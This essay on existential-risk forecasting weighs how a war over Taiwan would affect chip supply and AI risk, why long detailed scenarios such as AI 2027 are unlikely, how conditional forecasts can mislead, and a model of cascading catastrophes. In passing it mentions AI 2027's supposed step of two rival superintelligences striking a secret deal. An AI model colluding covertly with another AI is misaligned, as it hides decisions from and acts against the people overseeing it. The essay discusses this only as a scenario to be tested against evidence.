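The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (DW, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor output in 2025 at nearly two-thirds. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market, which covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs, at over 78 percent. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance,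 but the three figures measure different things and don't conflict.

American officials have warned chip companies in secret briefings that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cripple their industry, as ABS News Service's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026) reports. Replacing Taiwan's supply would take a long time. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but the Stimson Center expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

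Estimates of the economic damage are scarce. In 2022 an American industry association commissioned a report which found that a blockade could cut American output by 11 percent and Chinese output by 16 percent, according to Finviz, which cites the New York Times. American output fell by only about 4 percent in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The chip industry was seeking subsidies for American factories in 2022, which gave it a reason to emphasize the danger. But the report came before most of the AI boom, and a blockade today might do more damage.

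The delay to AI is even less certain, but Gan's model of computing power and research speed allows a rough calculation. Suppose a war stops computing power from doubling every six months as usual, and the halt lasts two years, while existing chips keep working. At the end of the two years, research would be only about nine months behind. But the company would have a sixteenth of the computing power it had expected, so the delay would keep growing after supplies resumed and would approach two years unless chip production caught up.

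### Whether such a war would raise or lower the risk

A war that delayed AI might lower the total risk by giving safety researchers more time. It might also lead governments to start hurried military AI programmes, let China catch up with the United States, or turn nuclear. The table below treats each of these possibilities as a branch of a small tree. All the numbers are illustrative, and changes in existential risk are given in percentage points relative to a world without the war.

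| If there is a war | Probability | Change in risk if this happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supply of new AI chips stops for at least two years | 80% | −4 | −3.2 |
| Governments start hurried military AI programmes | 30% | +6 | +1.8 |
| The United States loses its lead, and the race gets closer | 50% | +1 | +0.5 |
| The war turns nuclear | 5% | +2 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

The full tree has sixteen end points because each of the four things may or may not happen. Since the effects add up here, the average change is the sum of the four contributions. The nuclear branch contributes little because the table includes only the chance that humanity never recovers, which is assumed to be 2 percent after a nuclear war. The table leaves out the deaths, which would be a terrible harm even if humanity recovered.

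On these numbers, the war slightly lowers existential risk. That would be true whatever the probability that the United States loses its lead, and even if the chance of nuclear war were 40 percent. The war would instead raise the risk if the chance of hurried military programmes were above about 43 percent, or if the chance of a long interruption in chip supply were below 60 percent. The next table varies these last two probabilities and holds everything else fixed.

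| Chance of a long chip shortage | 10% chance of military programmes | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 80% | −2.0 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 95% | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Five countries began nuclear work during the Second World War, which suggests that 30 percent is too low for the military programmes. At 60 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, the war would raise the total risk by one percentage point.

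The sizes of the effects are as uncertain as their probabilities. A four-point reduction for a two-year delay implies that each year of safety research removes two points of risk, which is twice McAleese's guess. Using that guess instead would also reverse the result. The tree also leaves out the background hazard during the delay, which would add a little risk. The tree can't establish whether a war would be good or bad for humanity's long-term survival, but it does show what would be most important to find out.

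### Long chains and vivid stories

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11 percent chance of coming true. Lifland accepts this trade-off between detail and likelihood in the interview with AXRP. The group wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and thought a specific hypothesis could be worth working out even if it was unlikely.

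A catastrophe can be more likely than any one story that leads to it. If twenty sequences of events lead to the same catastrophe, each has a 1 percent chance, and no two can happen together, the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance. Similarly, Baum and colleagues describe the double catastrophe as a family of scenarios because the collapse could have many causes and come at many times.

People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though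 an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a break.

One safeguard is to ask for separate evidence for each step of a scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence of serious harm from AI does not show that the harm would spread around the world, that nobody could stop it or that survivors could not recover. The paper doesn't estimate an overall probability.

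In the double catastrophe, several climate models support the rapid rebound in temperature, but Baum and colleagues say there is virtually no understanding of how a society that had already collapsed would cope with it. The claim in *AI 2027* that AI will speed up AI research has much more support than it did in 2025, but METR's work provides little evidence about the scenario's later steps, such as whether two rival superintelligences would strike a secret deal.

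A scenario that builds towards one outcome also tends to leave out effects that make that outcome less likely. Baum and colleagues mention that a world with stable temperatures might withstand wars and pandemics better, but their formula gives the collapse the same probability with and without spraying. Suppose stable temperatures lowered the chance of a collapse from 5 to 4 percent, and one collapse in ten was permanent. That would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, as much as removing all the climate risk in the earlier calculation.

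### What conditional forecasts can add

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. Forecasters can make one without writing a whole story, and others can check it if the condition comes true.

The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to make all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. For the November update, Lifland and colleagues added a further condition by keeping only the simulated futures from their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May, because the acceleration then looked slower than in most of the futures they had kept. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously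 put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50 percent.

These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, so they can't show how a pause would change the risk. To find that out, the same forecasters would also have to estimate the risk with a pause.

Even a matched pair of forecasts can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense or calm over the next decade. War over Taiwan has an 18 percent chance in the tense world and a 2 percent chance in the calm one. A later nuclear catastrophe has a 5 percent chance in the tense world and a 1 percent chance in the calm one, whether or not there is a war over Taiwan. A perfect forecaster who did not know which world this was would put the chance of the catastrophe at 4.6 percent if the war happens and 2.8 percent if it doesn't. The forecasts differ by 1.8 points only because the war is evidence that the world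 is tense.

To measure a war's effect, forecasters therefore have to compare worlds that are alike until the war starts. They could do this by giving separate estimates for a tense and a calm world, or by asking about a war that begins by accident.

### Several catastrophes at once

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from Stanford University, combines five narratives set between 2025 and 2075 with a numerical model. The narratives describe a climate disaster, a world war, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse. The paper translates them into changes in 19 indicators, including economic growth and trade, then combines the shocks to estimate their combined effect.

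In the model, the world recovers within 25 years of any single catastrophe, even a very severe one. If several strike in quick succession around 2050, a long depression may follow, with no visible recovery within 25 years. If each shock also makes the others moderately worse, three to five catastrophes are enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

The model's shocks are milder than these descriptions suggest. A "high" impact is a 50 percent change in an indicator's growth rate, and most shocks slow growth without reversing it. If an economy grows by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3 percent, after 25 years it is 31 percent smaller than it would have been, but still 45 percent larger than when it started. That loss is serious, but very different from the destruction of cities and farms in a nuclear war. The model also leaves out deaths, so it can't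 show how economic decline would lead to extinction. Its recovery time of 25 years is far shorter than the centuries or millennia that some researchers expect after a global collapse.

The extinction result also depends on an assumption about how strongly the shocks interact. Three shocks that each remove 20 percent of the remaining output leave 51 percent. If each shock is instead 1.5 times as large as the one before, they remove 20, 30 and 45 percent of the remaining output and leave only 31 percent. The model is useful for showing how much this interaction matters, but measuring it would require evidence from real disasters that overlapped.

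If the five catastrophes were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the chance of three or more different ones in the same decade would be about 0.8 percent. The true chance would be much higher if one event made several of the others more likely. A war over Taiwan, for example, could bring a financial crash, a nuclear confrontation and a hurried AI programme within a few years.
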